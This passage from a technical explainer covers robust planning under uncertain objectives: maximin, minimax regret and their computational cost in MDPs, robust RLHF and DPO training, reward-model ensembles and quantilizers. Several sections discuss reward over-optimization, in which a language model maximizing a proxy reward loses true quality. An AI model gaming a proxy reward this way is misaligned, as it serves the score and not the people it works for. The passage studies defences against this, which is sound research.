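For every plotted interval that starts at 0, the midpoint rule's lowest expected value over the credal set is higher than maximin's, so maximin ranks the midpoint rule above itself. Maximin also rejects itself when the interval runs from 0.1 to 0.3. Maximality and E-admissibility reject themselves for a range of intervals, because the midpoint rule has a higher expected value than they do under every distribution in the set. Two further tests, one with three states and one with three options, gave the same results. In the test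 with three options, maximality also ranked E-admissibility above itself.

Plain maximin, which uses no probabilities, passes the test, but only because the agent might face a choice in which both options are worth 0. That possibility gives every rule the same worst case, so maximin ranks no other rule above itself.

Maximin can also miss a sure gain, much as in Elga's two-bet example. In Pettigrew's example, an agent chooses between 1 for certain and 3 if it rains tomorrow, and then between 1 for certain and 3 if it *doesn't* rain. Maximin picks the sure amount both times, for a total of 2, while taking both gambles guarantees 3. Pettigrew doesn't think such cases refute maximin by themselves, because a rule that does badly in one sequence of choices might do well enough in others to compensate. The self-recommendation test is meant to evaluate a rule over all the possible choices together,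 by the rule's own standard.

The test assumes the agent has precise beliefs about which decisions it will face, which is odd for an agent whose other beliefs are imprecise. The midpoint rule also needs a reason for favoring the middle of the interval. When the interval reflects complete ignorance about a goal, its midpoint depends on how the designer divided up the objectives, just as equal weights do.

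Pettigrew's result for maximin also depends on applying the rule afresh to each decision. Suppose the robot instead chooses a single policy at the start, the one with the highest lower expectation across all the decisions it might face. The midpoint rule is one of the available policies, so its lower expectation can't be higher than that of the chosen policy. A resolute maximin agent therefore has no reason to switch to the midpoint rule, although it may have to make choices that maximin would rule out if applied to each decision separately.

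## The cost of computing robust plans

The robot in the study can check its five plans one at a time. But an MDP with 20 states and 5 actions has about 95 trillion deterministic policies, so an agent needs a way to find a robust one without listing them all. The difficulty of this depends on the decision rule.

Firm comparisons, optimal demonstrations and known bounds on rewards all impose linear inequalities on the reward function. Together they confine it to a polytope, the set of all r with Wr ≤ w, where each row of the matrix W and the matching entry of w give one inequality. A credal set defined by linear inequalities over a finite list of objectives also reduces to a polytope, because each distribution in the set affects expected values only through its mean objective.

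| Task | What the agent has to solve |
|---|---|
| Find a maximin policy | One linear program |
| Check a policy against a default | One linear program |
| Check whether a policy is E-admissible | One linear program |
| List every E-admissible deterministic policy | Many programs, since the list can be exponentially long |
| Find a minimax regret policy when the polytope has few corners | One planning problem per corner, then one linear program |
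| Find a minimax regret policy from the inequalities alone | An NP-hard problem |

A linear program is the problem of finding the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum of unknowns that satisfy linear inequalities. Computers can solve one in time polynomial in its size. No algorithm can solve every instance of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

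### Maximin as a linear program

With starting distribution μ, the attainable occupancy measures are the non-negative d that satisfy, for every state s′,

Σₐ d(s′, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) d(s, a).

The left side is how often the agent is in s′, and the right side adds up the ways it can get there, either by starting there or arriving from another step. These conditions are linear. Maximin is difficult because it contains a second optimization, in which the adversary chooses r from the polytope to minimize d · r.

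Linear programming duality turns the adversary's minimization into a maximization. Suppose a robot divides its time between two tasks with unknown rewards r₁ and r₂. The data show only that neither reward is negative and that r₁ + r₂ is at least 4. If the robot spends three quarters of its time on the first task, its value is

0.75r₁ + 0.25r₂ = 0.5r₁ + 0.25(r₁ + r₂) ≥ 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 4 = 1.

The guarantee of 1 comes from adding up known inequalities with suitable weights. In general, let z hold a non-negative weight for each inequality, chosen so that Wᵀz = −d. Then

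d · r = −z · (Wr) ≥ −w · z

for every r in the polytope. Duality says that the best choice of weights gives exactly the worst-case value. The agent can therefore choose its plan and the weights together:

maximize −w · z over d and z, subject to Wᵀz = −d, z ≥ 0 and d attainable.

In the example, the solution divides the time equally, which guarantees 2. Replacing d with d − d₀ in the condition on z maximizes the worst-case improvement over a default d₀ instead. Holding d fixed as well gives the vetting test.

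For a finite list of objectives, the agent can simply maximize a number t subject to t ≤ d · rᵢ for each objective rᵢ. McMahan, Gordon and Blum, in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, found a faster method for large problems. Their robot had to cross a mapped room while avoiding the view of a sensor whose position it didn't know. Each possible position gave a different cost function. The method keeps a short list of routes and a short list of sensor positions, and repeats three steps:

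1. Solve the small game in which both sides use only their lists. This gives a mixture of routes and a mixture of sensor positions.
2. Find the best route against that mixture of positions, using an ordinary route planner, and add it to the list.
3. Find the worst position for that mixture of routes, and add it to the list.

The results of the last two steps bound the game's value from both sides, so the user can stop early with a known error. On a grid of 54 by 45 cells with 32 sensor positions, the method took 1.9 seconds and the full linear program took 56.8. On a grid of 135 by 113 cells with 92 positions, it took 18.3 seconds instead of 8,713, though part of that gap arose because the computer was short of memory. The method is faster because most routes never enter the list. If they all did, it would be slower than the full program. *Optimal Mixed Strategies for Cost-Adversarial Planning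 Games* (2022) uses the same approach with a general-purpose planner, for example in a security game about patrols.

### Testing a single policy

A policy d is E-admissible if its regret is zero under some objective in the set. The agent can find its *smallest* regret by solving

minimize (1 − γ) μ · V − d · r over r and V,

subject to Wr ≤ w and V(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) for every state and action. For a fixed r, the smallest V that meets these conditions gives the value of the best policy from each state, so the quantity being minimized is d's regret under r.

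If the answer is zero, the program has found an objective that makes d optimal. If it is positive, the minimax theorem gives

min_r max_e (e − d) · r = max_e min_r (e − d) · r > 0,

so some policy e beats d under every objective in the set. Solving the maximin program with d as the default finds it. Every policy therefore comes with either an objective in its favour or a rival that rules it out. For tidying the edges (plan C), the smallest regret is 0.75, at the blend that gives objective 1 a weight of 3/8. The rival is the mixture of A and B that is worth 3.75 under both objectives.

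The agent learns nothing from this test if the set contains a constant reward function, because every policy is optimal under that function. The designer has to exclude such functions, for example by requiring one known outcome to be better than another by a fixed amount.

### Why minimax regret is harder

To find a policy's *largest* regret, the adversary has to solve

maximize g · r − d · r over g and r,

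where g is a rival policy. The term g · r multiplies two sets of unknowns, which makes the problem bilinear instead of linear. In the maximin problem, by contrast, the adversary chooses only r.

Regret is a convex function of r. As the objective changes from objective 1 to objective 2, plan C's regret falls from 7 to 0.75 and then rises to 3. Going downhill from any point leads to the minimum. The maximum is at one of the ends, or at a corner of the polytope in higher dimensions, and going uphill may lead to the wrong one, such as the end where regret is 3. If 50 rewards each lie between a lower and an upper bound, the polytope has 2⁵⁰ corners, more than a thousand trillion.

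Xu and Mannor (2009), in *Parametric regret in uncertain Markov decision processes*, prove that finding a minimax regret policy is NP-hard. Xu (2009), in *Robust Decision Making and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, shows that it is already NP-complete to decide whether one given policy's maximum regret is at least 1. The proof uses a known hard puzzle, which asks whether a set of linear inequalities has a solution in which every variable is 0 or 1:

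1. The given policy always earns −1.
2. The alternative leads to a series of choices, one for each variable xᵢ in the puzzle. Each choice is between a reward of −xᵢ and a reward of xᵢ − 1, where xᵢ can be anything from 0 to 1.
3. The polytope of reward functions requires the xᵢ to satisfy the puzzle's inequalities.
4. The better reward in each choice is 0 if xᵢ is 0 or 1, and negative otherwise. A rival can therefore earn 0 overall, giving the policy a regret of 1, exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

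Maximum regret may therefore be hard to calculate for an agent that wants to use it as a limit on the value of asking a question.

The problem is easy to solve if the polytope has few corners. The agent first finds the best value V\*(rᵢ) at each corner rᵢ by ordinary planning. It then minimizes δ subject to δ ≥ V\*(rᵢ) − d · rᵢ for every corner. With two objectives, as in the study, the agent solves two planning problems and a small linear program.

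This shortcut requires every candidate to have the same transition probabilities. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding the best single deterministic policy is NP-hard if these probabilities can differ, even for a finite list of candidates. The proof translates a logic formula into an MDP in which the policy picks a truth value for each variable and each candidate checks one clause. A policy with zero regret exists only if some assignment satisfies the formula.

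Their exact algorithm, KAPS, searches over restrictions on the policy and discards any branch that cannot improve on the best policy found so far. With a five-minute limit, it proved its answer optimal on nine of 13 test problems, compared with three for an earlier exact method. On a disaster-rescue problem with 32 states, its policy had a maximum regret of 0.34, compared with 0.57 for an approximate method from *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020).

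Lutz and colleagues also study agents that will learn which candidate is true just before they act, but can prepare only a few policies. Going from one prepared policy to two reduced regret the most, and eliminated it on two of the benchmarks.

### Constraint generation

An agent can often avoid checking every corner, because only a few of them affect the answer. Regan and Boutilier use this in the agent that asks questions to reduce its regret. The method is called constraint generation:

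1. Start with any policy and an empty list of objectives.
2. Find the objective and rival that give the current policy its largest regret, and add that objective to the list.
3. Find the policy with the smallest maximum regret over the listed objectives. This is a linear program.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the search for a worse objective finds no regret larger than the one the linear program reported.

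For the study, starting with plan A, the rounds are:

| Round | Policy | Largest regret over the list | Largest regret over all objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | – | 6, under objective 2 |
| 2 | B | 0 | 10, under objective 1 |
| 3 | A with probability 0.625, otherwise B | 3.75 | 3.75 |

The true minimax regret is at least the regret over the list and at most the regret over all objectives. If the agent has to stop early, the difference between these two bounds tells it how far its policy could be from the best. In tests on random MDPs with 10 states and 5 actions, this difference shrank quickly in the early rounds.

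Finding the worst objective takes nearly all the computing time. Regan and Boutilier express this search as a mixed-integer program, with a 0-or-1 variable for each state-action pair indicating whether the rival takes that action. The running time rose steeply with the number of states. Letting the variables take fractional values turns the search into a linear program, and the resulting error in minimax regret was well under 10% on average. On the problem with two servers and 900 state-action pairs, each calculation then took less than three seconds. However, the agent may miss the worst objective, so the procedure might not converge to the right answer. The regret it reports is still a valid lower bound on minimax regret, but it no longer shows how bad the chosen policy could be.

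### The witness algorithm

The worst rival for any policy is always optimal for some objective in the set. If the agent has a list of all policies that are optimal for some objective in the set, it can use a linear program for each one to find the objective under which that policy most outperforms the current one. This replaces the mixed-integer program with many small linear ones. Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, found this method about ten times as fast on very small random MDPs.

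Their witness algorithm compiles the list:

1. Pick any objective in the set, find its best policy, and put that policy on the list.
2. Take a policy from the list and make one change to it: if the agent starts in state s, it takes action a first and then follows the policy as before.
3. Use a linear program to look for an objective under which the changed policy beats every policy on the list. Such an objective is called a witness.
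4. If there is a witness, find its best policy by ordinary planning, add it to the list, and look for another witness for the same change.
5. Otherwise try the next change, and stop after trying every change to every listed policy.

To see why the list ends up complete, suppose that it lacks the best policy for some objective r, and that no listed policy is equally good. Let f be the best listed policy under r. Since f isn't optimal, some single change improves it under r. The changed policy then beats everything on the list, so r is a witness and the algorithm would not have stopped. (The argument assumes that the agent has some chance of starting in each state.)

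The running time is polynomial in the size of the MDP and the length of the final list, but the list can be very long. Regan and Boutilier measured its length on random MDPs with 64 states, described by six yes-or-no features. The reward was a sum of terms that each depended on one feature, and they varied the number of features that affected the reward from one to four. Each of these features adds two dimensions to the reward function, one for each of its values.

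| Dimensions of the reward function | Mean number of policies optimal for some objective | Mean running time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.05 | 1.1 seconds |
| 4 | 10.2 | 4.6 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 1,178 seconds |
| 8 | 6,116 | 80,642 seconds |

The last figure is more than 22 hours, with a standard deviation almost as large, so the time varied widely between problems. The number of states mattered much less. With two relevant features, increasing it from 4 to 64 raised the mean number of policies only from 3.5 to 11.3, and the running time was still under five seconds. But when every state-action pair had its own unknown reward, some MDPs with no more than seven states had over 1,000 such policies.

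Each policy on the list is best in one region of the space of reward functions. A space with more dimensions can hold more regions, but adding states that share the same few reward terms makes little difference. A designer can therefore greatly reduce the computation needed for robust planning by describing the possible objectives with a few features, such as floor space and the order of the papers. However, these features may leave out something the owner cares about, such as finding a particular folder.

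Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, find the regions by moving from each one to its neighbours. They calculate the boundaries of a policy's region, pick an objective just across each boundary, and plan for it. The running time grows linearly with the number of policies, and in their tests the algorithm was orders of magnitude faster than the witness algorithm. It still has to visit every region, so long lists of policies remain a problem.

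### Approximate methods and larger problems

An agent may need only a short list of policies to measure regret against. Suppose that, for every objective in the set, the best listed policy is within ε of the best possible value. Regan and Boutilier prove that the policy with the lowest maximum regret against this list has a true maximum regret within 2ε of the minimum. The bound can be tightened to ε, because adding the unlisted policies to the comparison can raise any policy's maximum regret by at most ε and cannot lower it.

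On MDPs with 256 states, a list of 500 policies brought the relative error in minimax regret below 2%. Building the list took just under two hours on average, but the agent only had to do it once, before asking the user anything. Each calculation of minimax regret then took less than 0.4 seconds. Oh and Kim built partial lists by following random straight lines through the space of reward functions. On problems with 64 states and an average of about 10,700 policies to find, they needed 842 policies and 32.5 seconds to get within 1%.

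These experiments measured the error against the exact answer, which an agent in use wouldn't have. In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, Regan and Boutilier calculate ε as they build the list. The error is always largest at a corner of one of the regions, so they check the corners and add the best policy for the corner where it is largest. After 500 policies, ε had fallen below 1% of its starting value. As the user's answers to questions shrink the set of objectives, a linear program removes policies that aren't best for any remaining objective, which makes room for more useful ones.

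Sampling objectives is simpler. With 100 samples, minimax regret requires solving 100 planning problems and one linear program, however many corners the polytope has. But the guarantee covers only the sampled objectives and mixtures of them. Samples from the middle of a polytope can miss the corners, where regret is highest, so the agent will tend to underestimate its maximum regret. Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues, in *Regret based Robust Solutions for Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, sample possible models this way and then bound the error.

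When there are too many states to list, an agent can search only those it might reach from its current position. Monte Carlo tree search, which helped computers master Go, simulates many possible futures and concentrates on the most promising actions. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (Dam, Panaganti and colleagues, 2025) introduces a robust version. After each simulated step, the agent updates its estimate of the action's value using the worst reward and the worst next-state probabilities within a fixed distance of what it has observed. It adds a bonus to actions it has rarely tried, so it doesn't dismiss them too early.

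The error in the estimated value shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n simulations, the same rate as for ordinary tree search. Each worst-case update is only slightly slower, taking time proportional to S log S instead of S for S states. But the constants in the error bound are unknown, so the agent can't use the theorem to work out how many simulations it needs. The method also requires a rectangular set, which lets the adversary change the objective at every step.

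In one experiment by Dam and colleagues, an agent crossed a frozen lake where it sometimes slipped. When the agent planned for a 30% chance of slipping and the true chance was 10%, the best robust version of the planner succeeded 58% of the time, compared with 15% for the ordinary version. Their experiments varied only the transition probabilities, so the results are weak evidence about uncertain goals. If only the rewards are uncertain, their method amounts to ordinary tree search with the lowest reward for each action.

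A language model has too many possible answers for an agent to list its policies or solve a linear program over them. Training can still be robust if there is a formula for the adversary's best reply, as there is for the KL penalty. If k reward models score each answer, training needs k scores instead of one, plus a little arithmetic, but no search for the worst objective. Minimax regret has a similar shortcut for some Wasserstein sets, which "Over-conservatism: what worst-case planning gives up" explains.

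Such formulas exist only for sets with a convenient shape, and these sets may leave out objectives that fit the data. Applying the KL formula to each answer separately also lets the adversary weight the reward models differently for each answer, which is more pessimistic than using one weighting for the whole policy. The formula gives the exact worst case for a given policy, but training a large model by small adjustments isn't guaranteed to find the policy with the best worst case.

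## Over-conservatism: what worst-case planning gives up

An agent may do badly even if it computes the worst-case plan exactly and follows it. Xu and Mannor warn in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes* that such a plan can be mediocre under every possible reward function. Excess caution has three sources, each with its own remedy.

The ambiguity set may be larger than the evidence requires. After the survey of 20 owners, maximin had the robot tidy the edges, which is worth 3. If the survey's figure of 0.55 is the true share of owners who care about floor space, boxing everything is worth 5.5, so the robot gives up 2.5 because the interval is wide. More data would narrow the interval safely. A designer who narrows it without more data recovers the 2.5 but loses the guarantee if the true share lies outside the narrower interval.

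The decision rule may score each action only by its worst case in the set. Compared with boxing everything, tidying the edges scores 3 more under objective 2 but 7 less under objective 1, and maximin ignores that loss of 7. The agent can instead give some weight to the average score, which requires probabilities for the objectives, or minimize regret, which requires a common scale for them.

Finally, the worst case in the ambiguity set may be an objective that nobody would hold. Suppose the designer adds a third objective, under which nothing in the study should move, and plans A to E score −20, −10, −5, 0 and −20. Maximin now chooses dusting, although an owner who asks for a tidy study presumably wants something moved. Minimax regret doesn't fix this, because the new objective also changes its choice, from boxing everything to tidying the edges. The designer can remove the objective or give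 it a low probability, but may be wrong that nobody would hold it, since an owner with an unusual filing system might want something close to it.

### Robust value and robust regret in training language models

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, engineers fit a reward model to their choices, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. These scores are only a proxy for what people want. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment by Gao and others in which the proxy score kept rising during training, while the score from a stronger reward model, used as the measure of true reward, rose at first and then fell. Researchers call this reward over-optimization.

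Wang and colleagues compare two ways to plan for errors in the proxy. For one prompt, let r̂ᵢ be the proxy score of answer i and πᵢ the probability that the language model gives that answer. The true scores may differ from the proxy scores, but the absolute differences add up to at most a budget δ.

Robust value is maximin. The adversary does the most damage by spending the whole budget on the model's most probable answer, so the lowest value is

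Σ πᵢr̂ᵢ − δ maxᵢ πᵢ.

Robust regret is minimax regret. Here the adversary picks an answer i, raises its score by δ, and compares the model with a rival that always gives that answer. The rival earns r̂ᵢ + δ, and the model earns its usual proxy score plus δπᵢ. The largest regret is therefore

δ + maxᵢ (r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ) − Σ πⱼr̂ⱼ.

Suppose there are three answers with proxy scores of 3, 2 and 1, and the error budget is 1.5.

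| Policy | Proxy score | Lowest value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the best answer | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Split evenly between the top two | 2.5 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| Best answer 5/6 of the time, second 1/6 | 2.83 | 1.58 | 0.42 |

Robust value selects the even split, and robust regret selects the last policy. Call r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ the uncovered score of answer i, which is high for good answers that the model rarely gives. A model that always gives the best answer has uncovered scores of 1.5, 2 and 1, so the most damaging rival gives the second answer. For each unit of probability moved to the second answer, its uncovered score falls by 1.5 and the proxy score falls by only 1. The shift therefore reduces worst-case regret until the first two uncovered scores meet at 1.75, when the second answer has a probability of 1/6.

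Wang and colleagues prove that the same procedure, which they call water-filling, works for any number of answers:

1. Find the level t at which the amounts by which scores exceed t add up to δ. In the example, (3 − 1.75) + (2 − 1.75) = 1.5.
2. For the answers above t, add up how far each one falls short of the top score. If the total exceeds δ, raise t until it doesn't. Here the total is 1, so t stays at 1.75.
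3. Give each answer above t, other than the best, a probability of (r̂ᵢ − t)/δ. The best answer gets the rest.

With a budget below 1, both rules always choose the best answer. With a budget of 6, robust value gives each answer a probability of 1/3, ignoring the proxy, while robust regret gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Robust regret also approaches an even split as the budget grows, but it favours answers with higher scores at every finite budget.

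### When the proxy's ranking is right

Wang and colleagues also prove that if the proxy ranks the answers correctly, robust regret earns at least as much true reward as robust value with the same budget. For any k, robust regret puts at least as much probability on the k best answers as robust value does. If the proxy scores in the example are exactly right, robust regret earns 2.83 and robust value earns 2.5.

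A model that always gave the best answer would earn 3. When the ranking is right, the agent has no need to hedge, so the theorem shows only that robust regret loses less than robust value by hedging unnecessarily. If the proxy overrates the best-scoring answer, which is really worth 1.5, robust value earns 1.75 and robust regret earns 1.58. In this example, robust regret earns 0.33 more than robust value when the proxy is right and 0.17 less when the proxy is as wrong as the budget allows.

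### The language-model experiment

A language model has too many possible answers to list, so the training method samples a group of answers to each prompt. Each answer is rewarded with its proxy score plus a bonus that increases with its uncovered score. The method hedges by adding reward to neglected good answers, whereas most cautious methods subtract reward from doubtful ones. The main version spreads the bonus over the group and uses the drift-dependent budget mentioned earlier. A "hard" version gives the whole bonus to the answer with the highest uncovered score.

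Wang and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model against a learned proxy. As the judge, they used a larger reward model that agreed with the proxy on 85.7% of pairs. The table gives each method's largest improvement in the judge's score during training, averaged over five random seeds. GRPO and PPO are standard algorithms that treat the proxy's score as the true reward.

| Method | Peak improvement |
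|---|---|
| Robust regret, main version | 1.43 |
| GRPO | 1.27 |
| PPO | 1.20 |
| Robust regret, hard version | 1.17 |
| Several reward models, average minus a penalty for disagreement | 1.00 |
| Several reward models, average | 0.94 |
| Robust value | 0.79 |

Robust value did worse than ignoring the uncertainty. Its budget was probably too large, since with a budget of zero it would be the same as ordinary training, and a smaller budget might have closed much of the gap. The hard version of robust regret also did worse than both standard algorithms, so minimizing regret was not enough by itself to improve on them.

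Wang and colleagues used a stronger reward model to set the initial budget and tune the other settings. A developer with no better measure of quality than the proxy couldn't do this, and wouldn't know when quality had peaked during training. The stronger reward model was also learned, so the experiment doesn't show which answers people would have preferred.

### Mixing the average with the worst cases

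A designer can also let the worst cases influence a plan without deciding it. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, introduced a method called BROIL that scores a plan by

λ × (average value) + (1 − λ) × CVaR.

A plan's CVaR is its average value over the worst fraction f of the agent's posterior. With two equally likely objectives and f = 0.5, CVaR is the plan's lowest value, so the score is the same as in the Hodges–Lehmann compromise. With f = 0.8, boxing everything has a CVaR of (0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 10)/0.8 = 3.75, so the robot prefers it to tidying the edges even at λ = 0.

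CVaR also limits the influence of objectives that hardly anyone holds. Suppose the objective under which nothing should move has a probability of 0.01, and the other two are equally likely. With f = 0.5, tidying the edges has a CVaR of 2.84 and dusting has 1.96, so even at λ = 0 the robot goes back to tidying the edges.

The method is cheap to compute because CVaR is the largest value, over all thresholds σ, of

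σ − (1/f) Σ pᵢ max(0, σ − vᵢ),

where vᵢ is the plan's value under objective i. One linear program can therefore choose the threshold and the plan together. Brown and colleagues solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

Their first experiment involved a machine that wears out. Leaving it alone cost little on average, but an old machine could be very costly. The agent planned with 2,000 sampled reward functions and a CVaR over the worst 1%. At λ = 1 it never replaced any parts. At λ = 0 it always replaced them in the oldest machines and sometimes in younger ones. Values in between greatly improved the worst cases and lowered the average return only a little.

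In the second experiment, a demonstrator crossed white squares on a grid and avoided red ones, but never showed what to do in a corner where the shortest way out crossed red. An agent that maximized the average took the shortcut. At λ = 0, an agent that scored plans by their value still crossed one red square, because white squares might be penalized too. An agent that scored plans by their improvement over the demonstrator avoided red completely. BROIL outperformed a fully adversarial method by Syed and others in both the average and the worst cases, but Brown and colleagues measured this on the same posterior that BROIL had optimized.

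Javed and colleagues extended BROIL to continuous movement and found tasks where hedging helped a great deal. In one, a robot had to infer from three comparisons that it should collect litter and stay out of a grey border. It collected 8.4 pieces per episode with BROIL at λ = 0.8, the best setting they tried, which puts most of the weight on the average. It collected 1.6 when it maximized the mean reward function, which gave about as much reward for being in the white area as for collecting litter.

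In another task, a robot arm had to reach a target, sometimes past a region that no demonstration had entered. The hedging arm spent 1.7 steps per episode in the region and 102 at the target, compared with 13.5 and 94.5 for the arm that used the mean. In a navigation task, putting all the weight on the worst cases (λ = 0) gave a lower average and a worse CVaR than λ = 0.2. Javed and colleagues attribute this to unstable training.

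The designer still has to choose λ. Xu and Mannor combine performance under the estimated rewards with the lowest value, and compute the best plan for every λ so that the designer can see the whole tradeoff before choosing. In their machine-maintenance example, moving from planning only for the estimate to planning only for the worst case raised the expected cost from about 16.8 to 18.8 and cut the worst-case cost from 29.3 to 25.7. For the study, with equal weights as the estimate and randomization allowed, the robot boxes everything if λ is above 0.75, and otherwise uses the mixture of A and B that is worth 3.75 under both objectives.

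### Combining several reward models

Some developers train several reward models and combine their scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* shows that all three come from the KL-penalized score in "Ambiguity sets: which objectives the data leave open". That score approaches the average when the penalty b for changing the weights is very large, and the lowest score when b is very small. If the scores are Gaussian, it equals mean − variance/(2b), which is the variance rule. For other distributions, the variance rule is only an approximation.

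Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer a score of 4 and the other two give it 0. The mean is 3.2 and the variance is 2.56.

| Price b | Exact score | Variance rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.82 | 2.88 |
| 1 | 1.54 | 1.92 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | −1.92 |

At b = 0.25, the variance rule gives the answer a lower score than any of the ten models does, so the rule's worst case does not correspond to any weighting of the models.

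The paper suggests averaging when a strong penalty already keeps the language model close to its starting point, and using the lowest score when the reward models might be wrong in arbitrary ways. Using the lowest score ignores the other models' scores, which may be why Eisenstein and others found that it can do worse than averaging when there are few models or their errors are similar. The paper recommends the variance rule for small groups, although with five models the typical error in the variance is about 71%. None of these rules helps when all the models overrate the same answer. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, averaging several models and penalizing their disagreement both did worse than ordinary training with one model.

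### Limiting what the adversary can change

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. Earlier robust versions let an adversary reweight the entire dataset, including the prompts and answers, so training could guard against prompts that hardly anyone would write. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) introduced DPO-PRO, which keeps the prompts and answers fixed and lets the adversary change only the preferences.

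If people prefer the first answer with estimated probability q, the adversary can choose any probability p in a chi-square set of radius ρ around q. The worst p is q plus or minus √(ρq(1 − q)), whichever goes against the model's prediction, cut off at 0 or 1. With ρ = 0.1, the adversary can move an estimate of 0.5 anywhere between 0.34 and 0.66, but an estimate of 0.9 only between 0.81 and 0.99. Training therefore discourages confidence mainly where people are divided. Using the formula adds almost no computation to training.

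Kim and colleagues tested three values of ρ on a general set of preferences, after reversing some of them. The table shows how often a language-model judge preferred the trained model's answers to the dataset's chosen ones. DrDPO is an earlier robust method.

| Preferences reversed | DPO-PRO | DPO | DrDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3–43.2% | 43.8% | 44.9% |
| 30% | 33.3–35.2% | 36.2% | 38.8% |
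| 60% | 28.0–29.0% | 27.0% | 25.5% |

DPO-PRO beat DPO only when most of the preferences were wrong, which is an extreme test. The results were better on a task with naturally unreliable preferences. A language model had to turn instructions such as "prioritize midday calls" into a reward function for deciding which 210 of 2,100 mothers would get a health worker's call each week. Without added noise, DPO-PRO scored up to 5,797 when judged by human-written reward functions, compared with 5,465 for DPO. A larger commercial model that refined its answers through repeated simulation scored 6,073, at a much higher running cost.

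*Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning* (Ahmed, Wang and Wang, 2026) makes the allowed error depend on the evidence for each option. An option that people have rarely compared gets a wider interval and a larger deduction. In a small grid world with risky and safe actions, this method raised the average return from 0.570 to 0.609 and cut rule violations by 73%. A simplified version for a language model left its accuracy at predicting preferences unchanged at 58%.

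### One plan for every size of set

A learned model often has no useful bound on its error, so there is no sound way to choose the size of the ambiguity set. In *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, Kurtz and van Parys (2026) look for a plan that does reasonably well at every size. For each size, they compare the plan's worst case with the best worst case that any plan could achieve. They choose the plan whose largest shortfall across all sizes is smallest.

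Suppose the robot in the study starts from the survey's estimate of 0.55 and doesn't know how much to trust it. It can randomize between boxing everything and sorting the papers.

| Probability of boxing everything | Shortfall if the estimate is exact | Shortfall if any weight is possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.75 |
| 0.375 | 1.75 | 0 |
| 0.574 | 1.19 | 1.19 |

The first plan is best if the estimate is exact, and the second is the maximin mixture. The third is not best at either extreme of the set's size, but its shortfall is at most 1.19 at any size in between. The robot only has to check the two extremes because each plan's worst-case value changes linearly as the set grows.

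This differs from ordinary minimax regret, which compares a plan with the best plan for each objective separately. Kurtz and van Parys show that ordinary minimax regret can protect an agent less than trusting the estimate would. In their example, a company chooses a site for a delivery hub, and each customer's frustration is the square of their distance from it. The minimax regret site causes more frustration than the site based on the estimate, both when the estimate is right and in the worst case for every size of ambiguity set. Minimax regret can lead the agent to reject a safer choice because it gives missed gains in favourable cases as much weight as losses in unfavourable ones.

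Kurtz and van Parys also tested the methods on choosing items to meet a required total weight at the lowest cost, when the costs were uncertain. Ordinary worst-case planning balanced average and worst-case costs well only with sets so small that they contained none of the training data, so their formal guarantees covered nothing that had occurred. Once the radius parameter passed about 17% of the value needed to cover 99% of the data, enlarging the set raised both the average and the worst observed cost.

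With normally distributed costs, most versions of the new method achieved a better balance than the alternatives, and its guarantees covered the whole range of the data. It took about six seconds per problem, while the other methods took about one. When a few costs were extremely high, the versions that allowed the shortfall to grow quickly with the size of the set had some of the lowest average costs but higher worst-case costs than most of the alternatives. The designer no longer has to choose the size of the set, but must decide how much worse the plan may become as the estimate gets less reliable.

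## Robust planning and mild optimization

An agent with an unreliable objective can also use mild optimization, which means deliberately stopping short of the plan that scores highest on the proxy. Unlike robust planning, mild optimization involves no set of objectives and no imagined adversary. Several forms of it still lead to the same choices as robust planning, each under a particular assumption about how the proxy could be wrong.

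### What a quantilizer does

A proxy can be a good guide to ordinary behaviour and a bad guide at the very top of its own scale. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs:

| Output | Probability before training | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

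Before training, the proxy score has a correlation of about 0.88 with true quality. But a model that maximizes the proxy always produces output 3, which has a true quality of 0.4, while the untrained model averages 0.74.

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantilizer for such cases. It starts with a base distribution over actions, ranks the actions by the proxy, and samples from the top fraction q. In the example with q = 0.5, the top half contains all of output 3's probability, which is 0.02, and 0.48 of probability from output 1. Dividing these by 0.5, the quantilizer produces output 3 with probability 0.04 and output 1 with probability 0.96, for an average quality of 0.88.

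The base might be the actions a person would take, weighted by how likely they are. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the resulting agent as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the base, so the expected harm from unforeseen side effects is at most 1/q times the base's. For example, an agent that samples from the top tenth can do at most ten times as much damage, on average, as one that imitates the base.

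### From an error bound to a quantilizer

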